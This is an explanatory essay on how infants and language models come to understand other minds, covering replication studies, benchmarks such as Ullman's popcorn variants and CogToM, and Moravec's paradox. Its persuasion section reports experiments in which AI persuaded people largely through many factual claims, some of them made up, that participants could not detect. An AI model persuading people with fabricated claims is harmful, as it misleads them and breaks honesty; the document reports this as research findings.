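Most of the support for an inborn understanding of belief came from one experiment. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, measured how long 56 infants looked at an actor's actions instead of asking them questions. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Each infant saw the actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some conditions the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that now held the toy than when she reached for the one where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, more than two years before most children can say where Sally will look.

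A simpler explanation is that infants had learned a rule about behaviour, such as that people search where they last saw a thing. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tried to rule this out by testing whether infants expect people to act on a mistaken belief about which object they are seeing. Their 18-month-olds watched a woman use two toy penguins, one solid and one that could be taken apart. While she was away, someone assembled the divisible penguin and put it under a transparent cover, and hid the solid one under an opaque cover. She had always found the divisible penguin in pieces, so she should mistake the visible, assembled one for the solid penguin and look for the pieces under the opaque cover. The infants' looking times suggested that they expected this, which a rule about where she last saw the toy would not predict.

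Other results count against the idea that infants attribute beliefs to particular people. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, repeated the hidden-toy task with 16-month-olds but had a different person come in to search. She had seen nothing and so had no belief about the toy, yet the infants expected her to search as if she shared the first person's belief.

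The large ManyBabies study of this question, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), used a different method to test something more basic than false belief. It used eye-tracking to record where people looked before a character acted, and compared scenes in which the character knew where its target was with scenes in which it didn't. The 703 adults looked ahead differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Pilot studies had shown, however, that toddlers can anticipate an action from its goal. Baillargeon was one of the many co-authors.

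Her 2005 experiment measured how long infants looked after an action, not where they looked before it, so this isn't a direct replication. Infants may also understand a scene but not move their eyes soon enough to anticipate what happens next. That problem had already undermined an influential false-belief experiment with two-year-olds. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán et al., 2021) repeated that experiment with 160 toddlers, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider anyone's belief, so the test provides little evidence about whether toddlers understand false beliefs.

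The other methods have not proved much more reliable. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four non-verbal tests and failed to replicate the results based on anticipatory looking and on live interaction. Kaltefleiter (2022) reports a large study that followed children from age two to four. The children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in another. This would be odd if they were following the character's belief, since both conditions require doing so.

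Other people seem to affect what infants remember well before age two. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, a 2025 study, used the widening of infants' pupils as a sign of surprise. In the experiment, a person saw an object in one place and missed its move to another. Nine-month-olds reacted as though the object were where that person had seen it. By 18 months, infants remembered its real location, though their surprise showed up in only part of the recording. The younger infants may simply have remembered best what someone else was attending to, without having any idea of belief. That bias would be useful because infants learn most things from adults.

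### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested whether infants judge people by how they treat others. The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When a researcher offered both characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

The ManyBabies version, reported in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and had usable data from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.34 percent chose the helper, consistent with choosing at random. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 percent chose the character that pushed it up.

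Luck is unlikely to explain such a large contrast with the original result. If infants had no preference, at least 26 of 28 would choose the helper in only about one experiment in 660,000. Something in the displays or the procedure probably differed. Critics had suggested that infants simply liked the climber's happy bounce at the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards the summit, which shows infants that it has a goal. But Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, received detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

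McMillan and colleagues warn that the ManyBabies result could be due to the hill scene, or to the study taking place during the pandemic, rather than to an absence of social judgement. The most recent positive result offers some support for the first explanation. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 paper, used a different story about a ball and measured where infants looked, rather than requiring them to make one clumsy choice by reaching. The infants looked more at helpers. Some preference for helpers may therefore exist by 11 months, but the hill experiment no longer gives good reason to think that six-month-olds have one.

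### What children learn from talk

The ordinary false-belief task, in which children answer a spoken question, has none of these replication problems. Wellman and colleagues (2001) combined 178 studies and found that children aged two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80 percent of the time. Children reached 50 percent correct at about 3 years and 8 months and continued to improve after that. As *Actions do not speak louder than words* points out, children start to pass superficially different versions of the task at about the same age, which suggests that they have learned something general rather than a trick.

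Age alone can't separate learning from maturation, because a four-year-old has both an older brain and more experience than a three-year-old. Studying deaf children helps, because those with deaf parents usually learn sign language from birth, while those with hearing parents often get little usable language for years. Schick and colleagues (2007) tested how well 176 deaf children between about four and eight understood what other people know and believe. Deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those of hearing parents were significantly behind, even on versions that used little language, so misunderstanding the question can't fully explain their delay. Children did better if they had larger vocabularies or could handle sentences like "she thinks the marble is in the basket", which can be true even when the marble is elsewhere.

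Deaf Nicaraguans had no shared language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought many deaf children together and the children began to create a sign language. Later pupils learned a richer version from the older ones. Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave older and younger signers a false-belief task that needed few words. The older signers, by then adults, used few signs for thinking and knowing, and mostly failed. The younger signers did better. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their performance improved.

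These adults had mature brains, jobs and friends, and had spent over twenty years watching other people. If maturation or observation were enough, they should have passed. The study is small and the groups differed in more than language, but the same people improved over time, which makes those other differences a less likely explanation. Before they improved, the adults may still have understood other minds well enough to manage in daily life, and lacked only a way to hold someone else's mistake in mind while they reasoned about it.

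Learning begins before children can pass the test. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 27-month-olds favoured a speaker who sounded certain, saying "know", over one who said "think". A toddler who can do this is already getting information from adults about whose beliefs to trust.

If children learn about minds from talk, those with similar upbringings should do about equally well on tests of that understanding, whatever their genes. Hughes and colleagues (2005) tested this with 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genetic differences mattered much, identical twins should have had more similar scores. The correlation between twins was 0.53 in both groups. Environmental differences accounted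 for most of the variation, and much of the family environment's effect on these scores overlapped with its effect on verbal ability. An earlier study of 119 pairs aged three and a half had suggested a large genetic influence, but the 2005 sample was nearly ten times as big.

Twin studies explain differences between people, but can't show how much of what people have in common is inborn. Almost everyone has two legs because of their genes, while most differences in the number of legs come from accidents. In the same way, all the twins could have had the same inborn mind-reading mechanism and differed only in how much practice their families gave them. The result supports Heyes and Frith on where differences come from, but doesn't rule out Leslie's mechanism.

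### Toddlers and apes

Comparing humans with other species can show what genes contribute to the abilities that all people share. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantity and cause, and included tracking a reward under moving cups and choosing a tool that would work. The social tests covered learning a solution by watching, understanding a pointing finger and following someone's gaze.

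| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests, correct | 74% | about a third | about a third |

Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers outscored chimpanzees on tests of social skills but not on tests of reasoning about the physical world. Better general intelligence should have raised the toddlers' scores on both, so the researchers concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which children use to learn other things from their culture.

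The comparison between apes and children favored the children, because the person who pointed, gazed or demonstrated was always a human, so the apes had to read another species. The children had also had two and a half years of human company and some language, so part of their advantage may be learned. But the apes had met plenty of people too, and no chimpanzee raised in a human home has grown up to converse or reason about other minds as a child does. The same experience affects the two species differently, so something inborn must differ. This could be a concept or a stronger interest in what other people are attending to. A child who constantly checks where adults are looking and copies what they do will learn far more about social behavior than an ape who doesn't.

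### How the work is probably divided

On present evidence, people most likely inherit a strong interest in other people and a brain that learns quickly from them, but gain an explicit understanding of belief largely through conversation. Newborns' interest in faces and toddlers' higher scores than apes on social tests are evidence of the inherited traits. The studies of deaf children, Nicaraguan adults and twins suggest that the understanding of belief is largely learned, although many psychologists once thought it came from maturation.

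The inborn part of this picture resembles Byrnes's account, but none of these studies tested whether the hypothalamus and brainstem direct social learning in the way he describes, or identified which rewards drive it. A bias in attention would explain much of the same evidence without any special social reward.

It is also hard to tell whether children work out a theory of other minds themselves or are taught one. Deaf children who learn language late see as much behaviour as other children, so their delay in understanding beliefs counts against the idea that a child can work out beliefs by observation. But conversation provides evidence as well as instruction. A child who hears "I thought you were at school" learns of a mistaken belief she might otherwise have missed, and can use it to improve her own theory. Gopnik and Wellman could therefore accept every result from the studies of deaf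 children and still hold that children build theories.

The case for an inborn understanding of other people's beliefs is weaker than it was in the decade after Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment. The failed replications don't refute it, though, because most of them used methods that can miss an ability the child has. The penguin experiment remains hard to explain by simple rules, and directly replicating it with several hundred infants would be more informative than another test of anticipatory looking. Nobody has shown whether the assumption that people act sensibly to reach their goals is inborn or learned very early. Twelve-month-olds make this assumption, but they are old enough to have learned it.

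Babies inherit a bias towards faces and a concern for how other people react, and the concern matters more to someone building a machine. A baby needs the bias because the world is full of other things to look at. Developers choose what a machine learns from, so they can replace the bias with examples of people, and a program trained on text receives an enormous amount of the talk from which children learn. The concern for other people's reactions is harder to replace because it affects which situations a child seeks out and which mistakes she corrects.

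## How well machines handle social tasks

Language models learn about social life from text rather than experience, and that text is full of quarrels, apologies, gossip and advice. It probably also includes many of the stories that psychologists use to test children. Researchers have therefore found it easy to get models to talk sensibly about what people think, but much harder to find out whether the models could handle a situation nobody has written about.

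### A bag of popcorn

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. According to *ToMBench* (2024), he claimed that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. The best model he tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children.

In one of Michal Kosinski's stories, a woman called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. "Chocolate" is the right answer because Sam has only the label to go by.

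Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to this story. In one version, the bag is transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so she will believe the bag contains popcorn, whatever is on the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent.

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" |
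|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

A program that always completed the sentence with the word on the label would get the original story right and the other four wrong, just as GPT-3.5 did. In the original, this shortcut gives the same answer as reasoning about Sam, so a correct answer is no evidence of which one the model used. Critics compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for signs of when to stop tapping. (This is a little unfair to the horse, who was at least reading people.)

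The model was also sensitive to details unrelated to Sam. When the bag was transparent and GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what she loves eating, it favoured popcorn. Ullman had first reported the opposite, and traced the difference to an extra space in his prompt.

He argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised a table. That seems right about GPT-3.5, but the failures may not all come from ignorance about minds. In another altered story, someone moves a man's cat from a glass chest to a transparent box while the man is out, and the reader has to realise that he will see the cat when he returns. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that many such errors disappear when the story spells out what the change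 implies about the world. A model that needs this help may understand that people believe what they see, but fail to work out who can see what.

Later models did better. According to the same review, a 2024 study found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony, though its training data probably included many of the tasks. To get around this problem, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new stories written on the same principles as Ullman's. It tested reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are trained to write out their working before they answer. These models performed more consistently when the stories or the wording changed. De Haan and colleagues think they have become more reliable at finding answers that earlier models could sometimes reach, rather than gaining a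 new way of thinking about minds. GPT-3.5's mistakes are now poor evidence about what machines can do, but Ullman's point about method still holds, since passing a test that resembles the training text shows very little.

### Harder written tests

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds. The best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80 percent right, while some models from 2023 got only about half. The models averaged over 90 percent on most questions of the kinds used in earlier tests.

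The models did worst at working out what another person perceives, such as how a scene looks from where someone else is standing. Their median score on these questions was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so something must have drawn them towards particular wrong answers. These scores may understate what the best models can do, because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and several were more than two years old.

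The overall score may overstate GPT-5.1's ability, however, because Tong and colleagues used the model to write most of the questions and revised or discarded any question on which its answer differed from the human annotators'. They also used the human answers as the answer key, so the test doesn't show how well an ordinary person would score.

People often disagree about these questions. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that human agreement is below 50 percent on 26 percent of the items in such tests. A model that gives the official answer to one of those items matches the test's author but possibly few other people.

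If social reasoning depended mainly on computing power, models should do better when they reason for longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and three sets of questions. HiToM uses stories in which characters deceive one another, with up to four levels of belief about belief. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing models, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. The table shows one pair of models from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. In each pair, only the second is a reasoning model.

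| Questions | GPT-4o | o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 61% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| ToMATO | 82% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| ToMBench | 80% | 82% | 76% | 80% |

Reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. When Gong and colleagues set o3 to reason more, its score on HiToM fell from 84 to 69 percent. They concluded that the methods behind recent progress in mathematics and coding don't fully carry over to social reasoning.

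This result would matter to anyone forecasting AI from hardware, because it would mean that extra computation can make a machine worse at understanding people. But a limit on response length may explain it instead. Where a model allowed it, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which is 8,000 to 10,000 characters at four or five characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM are concentrated in responses of that length, so some of them may be answers that were cut off. One of the remedies that worked also fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped a small model, Qwen3-8B, after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48 to 71 percent.

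### Using what one knows about others

Someone who knows that Sally will look in the wrong place can use this knowledge, for example by telling her where the marble is. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers assume that people will do this, but shouldn't assume the same of language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them.

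In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who notices the repeated move can win nearly every round, while one who chooses at random averages 0 points per round, about 1 point less than perfect play.

Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8 percent of its opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors. If it had played the winning response to each prediction, it would have fallen short of perfect play by 0.05 points per round. It actually fell short by 0.97, so it played almost as if it were choosing at random. Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but a poor one against an opponent who has just played rock fifty times. A simple program that counted past moves fell short by 0.08.

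The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a knowing-doing gap. The models in the experiment were already old, and one of the better ones, Mixtral, fell short by only 0.54. Riemer and colleagues also used separate prompts for the predictions and the moves, so the prompt for a move didn't include the model's prediction, whereas a person would remember their own.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the same gap. They placed groups of AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent could enter only some of the rooms, knew things the others didn't and could send only a few messages. To finish a task, the agents had to work out who needed to be told what. The researchers discarded any task that agents failed even when all of them knew everything, so that failures would reflect trouble reasoning about what other agents knew, not trouble moving around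 or handling objects.

None of the seven models completed any of the harder tasks in all three runs, but they answered an average of 45 percent of direct questions about what other agents knew. This gap probably overstates how much worse models are at acting on others' knowledge than at describing it, because the researchers generated the harder tasks largely from examples that leading models had failed to complete.

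The results were different on the standard tasks, for which the researchers used somewhat fewer failed examples. Google's Gemini Pro completed 39 percent of these tasks on average but answered only 28 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 percent on both. The experiment therefore shows that current models are unreliable in groups, but not that they generally know more about one another than they can use. Juneja and colleagues limited the depth of reasoning partly because deeper tasks are hard for people too. Without human scores, it is difficult to say how bad these results are.

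One leading model did better at a simpler game. In the version designed for *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each take on a profession, see the same four words and have to choose the same one without communicating. For example, one might be a nurse and the other a pilot, and the words might be "bandage", "cockpit", "uniform" and "water". If each knows the other's job, "uniform" is a good choice because it suits both. If only the nurse knows the other's job, she should choose "cockpit", since the pilot has no reason to think of nurses. If neither knows, the researchers consider "water" the best choice because it has nothing to do with either job.

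Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. It had trouble when neither player had information about the other's job, unless the prompt told it to consider what information its partner had. The other 13 models were all smaller or less capable. Most of them succeeded only 20 to 30 percent of the time when one player had more information than the other, usually because the better-informed player did not account for what its partner was missing.

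Rocca and colleagues didn't test people, who might not choose "water" either. A nurse who sees "cockpit" on the list could guess that her partner is a pilot. Two copies of one model also share tendencies, so they should agree more easily than two strangers would. Still, Gemini's choices changed in the right way when its partner's knowledge changed, which could not have happened if it only matched words to professions.

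### Conversation and persuasion

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes earlier versions in which the judge talked to one partner for five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports that models passed a three-party version, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person. This version is harder for the machine because the judge can compare the two. Judges who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine half the time.

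Passing a Turing test shows that a model can hold a short conversation without being identified as a machine. It is only weak evidence of how well the model understands the judge, since a vague or playful reply may seem human even if it doesn't respond to anything specific the judge said.

Persuasion is a better test in one respect, because success depends on a change in the other person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, three of them about British policy. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or one of several AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They compared the changes in rating with those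 of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the human persuaders, in points | How much further AI moved people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies. The researchers paid them to prepare, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance. In the main analysis, no individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI's average.

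The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

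At the same speed, the AI and a champion debater were equally persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reads people better. Matching a champion is still a remarkable result for a machine, but someone can persuade a stranger by presenting a lot of facts, without knowing much about what the stranger wants.

The fourth experiment is harder to explain by policy arguments alone. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by less than 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI more empathetic than the canvassers. But the researchers had told the AI to focus on what donations achieve, and the canvassers had to type appeals that many were presumably used to making in person.

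When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and took place between strangers, who lack the advantages of friends. Friends know each other's history and have to live with the results of what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust. Riemer and colleagues point out that developers rarely retrain a large model for each user, so a model that talks to someone for months has to adapt by consulting a record of earlier conversations. None of these experiments tested whether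 a model could come to know someone well in this way.

### Judging emotions

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five tests of how well people understand and manage emotions (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues had already reported a similar advantage for models in judging how to act in social situations (*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, 2024).

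Some of the questions are easy. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to decide whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is presumably relief. Other questions have no obvious answer. In one of these, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options include listening for a while and perhaps arriving late, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and offering to talk another day.

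The correct answers in that test come from a theory of conflict management, which specifies when to accommodate someone, when to compromise and so on. Each of five strategies is correct in exactly four of the 20 questions. A kind and sensible person could easily disagree with the key. A language model has an advantage because its training text probably includes the theory, and perhaps the questions, some of which are available online. Its score shows that it knows what psychologists recommend, which is useful, but not that it can notice when a colleague is about to cry.

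Schlegel and colleagues provide some evidence that the models hadn't just memorised answers. They had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test and gave both versions to a total of 467 people. The new questions were about as hard as the originals, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46. However, ChatGPT-4 had the original questions to work from, and writing a plausible variation is easier than responding to a real person.

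### Watching people

Written tests remove much of a machine's need to perceive social cues. In Maria's exchange with Tom about his job interview, she has to notice for herself that he pauses before saying "Fine". A written version would have to mention the pause, and a reader would guess from this that it matters.

People can tell at a glance whether two others are interacting. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that vision networks are much worse at matching human judgements of this kind, though they have become very good at recognising objects and actions. It cites a 2025 comparison by Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues, who found that the networks' judgements of whether two people were facing each other or interacting differed markedly from people's.

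The likely reason is that people rely on how bodies are positioned in three dimensions, including which way each person faces, and most networks don't capture this. The 2025 paper's title states its main conclusion, that simple features of body pose help people and machines understand social scenes. If so, the networks lacked a small amount of relevant information, and making them larger would be an inefficient way to supply it.

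Machines do better at recognising emotions from video, sound and text, where programs now match people, according to a review cited by Schlegel and colleagues. But a program can label an angry face correctly without working out whom the person is angry with, and working that out is closer to what people need in a group.

Conversational timing remains largely untested. Hackenburg's AI answered in under a second or after a delay the researchers had set, so it never had to judge when to speak. In a spoken conversation, a machine would have to decide whether a silence is an invitation to talk or a sign that the other person is still thinking, and the persuasion results don't measure how well it would do that.

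### Where a model's social knowledge comes from

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages, starting by training a network to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This teaches it about people because much of what people write is hard to predict without knowing what they want and believe. For example, the word that follows "Sally didn't know that Anne had moved the marble, so she looked in the" depends on where Sally thinks the marble is. A network can predict that word better by keeping track of beliefs, but also by learning that characters in such stories look in the old place. Ullman's changes to the popcorn story distinguish between these two possibilities.

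Developers then have people rate the network's responses or choose between them, and train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. A rater can teach tact this way without being able to explain it. This training may also make a model better at acting on what it knows. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the chat versions of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's moves slightly less well than the versions without this training, but played slightly better. The improvement in play was within the margin of error for each of the three model sizes, though all three showed it.

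Reasoning models receive further training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Few social problems have such answers. For example, a program cannot check whether someone should have asked a friend another question. This could explain why reasoning has improved faster in mathematics than in social tasks. The explanation does not depend on how many operations either requires.

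Human ratings make a machine's learning depend on how people react, which is part of the role Steven Byrnes assigns to inborn rewards. But a rater usually judges a reply in a conversation that will soon be over, whereas a child who hurts her brother's feelings has to share a room with him that night. Ratings can therefore teach a model to please people without teaching it much about how its behaviour affects them later.

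A network starts with random parameters and no built-in concept of belief, but this may not show that social knowledge can be acquired without inborn instincts, because people with those instincts wrote the training text. They noticed faces, cared what others thought of them and wrote about what they noticed. A model can learn from their writing without having the instincts, just as a person who has never felt pain can learn from others which injuries hurt.

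This reply is correct about where the knowledge came from. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show whether a smoker wants to quit, but a model's training text also contains smokers' accounts of trying to stop and other people's opinions about whether to believe them. The text thus supplies the shared assumptions that an observer would otherwise have to start with. The success of language models doesn't show that people could have developed these assumptions without inborn help.

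Recent language models can handle many altered false-belief stories, even though developers don't build in a mechanism for representing beliefs. This counts against the claim that each learner needs an inborn one. It also fits the evidence from deaf children and Nicaraguan signers that people learn about beliefs largely through conversation. But a model trains on far more language than any child could hear, so a child may need an inborn head start that a model doesn't.

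*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compares two similar networks that had to predict what would happen in moving scenes. One first learned to tell which things were animate and then used this to predict their behaviour, while the other learned both together. The first network made more accurate predictions and needed less data. It learned the concept from examples, so the result shows only that having the concept early would help infants, not that they are born with it.

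A more direct test would be to train a language model on text that describes what people do but never mentions what they think, know or want. The model would then be in a position somewhat like that of the older Nicaraguan signers. If it could still predict where Sam would look for her chocolate in new kinds of stories, that would show that a general learner can discover beliefs from behaviour. If it failed, today's models probably depend on people having already put the idea of belief into words.

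## Whether social ability will be matched last

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. The lowlands are arithmetic and rote memorisation, where machines had begun to replace human calculators and record clerks by the middle of the twentieth century. The foothills are chess and theorem proving, which the water had reached when he wrote in 1997. The peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He expected these to be flooded within another half century, or by about 2047, if progress continued at the same rate.

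That date is still two decades away, so nobody can say yet whether he was right about it. He grouped social interaction with walking and handling objects among the abilities machines would match late, but he gave no order among the three, so he didn't claim that social interaction would come last.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The 1998 paper places social interaction beside these skills without a separate argument, on the general ground that people are strong at whatever has long mattered for survival. The reasoning seems to be:

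1. Evolution has had a very long time to improve the abilities that matter for survival.
2. The brain therefore performs them efficiently, while it performs recent inventions such as chess inefficiently.
3. A machine needs more computing power to match an efficient use of the brain than an inefficient one.
4. Social interaction is one of the old, important abilities.
5. Machines will therefore match it late, when computers are fast enough.

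Chess shows that the third step produces little delay. By Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue needed only a thirtieth of a brain's computing power, because even Kasparov's brain was inefficient at chess. If conversation uses the whole brain at full efficiency, a machine would need 30 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, or perhaps 300 times, since Moravec thought a general-purpose computer might use ten times the resources of a specialised one. A factor of 300 is about eight doublings, which take 8 to 16 years at the rates he recorded. Machines as expensive as Deep Blue should therefore have been fast enough by about 2013, but chatbots were still poor then. Even on his own figures, most of the delay in producing machines that could talk was due to software.

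### Skills that evolution has had time to improve

The parts of social ability differ greatly in age. Monkeys recognise faces, respond to calls and keep track of rank, so these skills are much older than our species. Language is far more recent, and people rely on it to explain others' actions by their beliefs. The studies of deaf children and Nicaraguan signers suggest that children learn to do this largely through conversation. If so, evolution hasn't refined that skill as it has eyesight, and the argument from age doesn't apply to it.

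In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that a skill's age alone doesn't make it hard for machines to match. Natural selection must also have strongly favored animals that were better at it. He thinks this is true of seeing and moving but not of basic communication, which is old but faced little selection pressure until human culture began to develop quickly. An animal that communicates unusually well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. He adds that computers already exchange data with one another much faster than people do.

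This argument may be right about sending messages, but it is less convincing about understanding others. A monkey that can tell from a rival's posture that an attack is coming benefits even if no other monkey can do the same. Data transfer speed is also a poor comparison, because much of a conversation depends on what the speakers already share. Reading faces, postures and tones of voice therefore probably belongs with the heavily optimised skills, even if talking about beliefs doesn't.

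Erdil suggests that the less people differ at a skill, the more evolution has optimised it. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. Skills at which people differ greatly after equal training should be easier to automate. Persuasion falls in between. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters shifted people's views nearly twice as far as random members of the public did, although the debaters had also practised far more.

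The method gives the wrong answer for false beliefs. Nearly every adult knows that Sally will look in the basket, so this question should be among the hardest for a machine, but language models can usually answer it. People may differ so little because almost all of them have practiced conversation for years, rather than because evolution perfected the skill. Erdil warns that his method doesn't always work well.

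Face recognition is a more serious problem for the argument from age. Recognizing faces is an ancient skill that matters for survival, and nearly everyone is good at it, but programs could match photographs to names well before they could write a decent essay. Something other than evolutionary history must also affect the order in which machines match human abilities.

### Efficient skills can still be cheap

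Moravec rates a housefly's 100,000 neurons at about 100 MIPS, a millionth of his figure for the human brain. Insects have been flying for over 300 million years, and natural selection has worked against poor fliers because they are more likely to be eaten. Flight is thus a very old and thoroughly tested ability, but by his own measure it takes very little computing power.

The example shows that the third step of the argument also needs a premise about how much computation the brain uses for a task. If evolution has made the brain efficient at a task, engineers may find it hard to do the task with much less computation than the brain uses. But nobody knows how much the brain uses for social ability, so it doesn't follow that machines need more hardware for conversation than for chess, let alone more than for any other task.

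Erdil avoids this difficulty by attributing the gap mainly to software. He thinks leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and much more data, so the brain must have better algorithms wherever people still do better. He expects those algorithms to be best for the skills that evolution optimised most. He also expects machines to match a skill sooner if they can train on far more examples than a person encounters in a lifetime.

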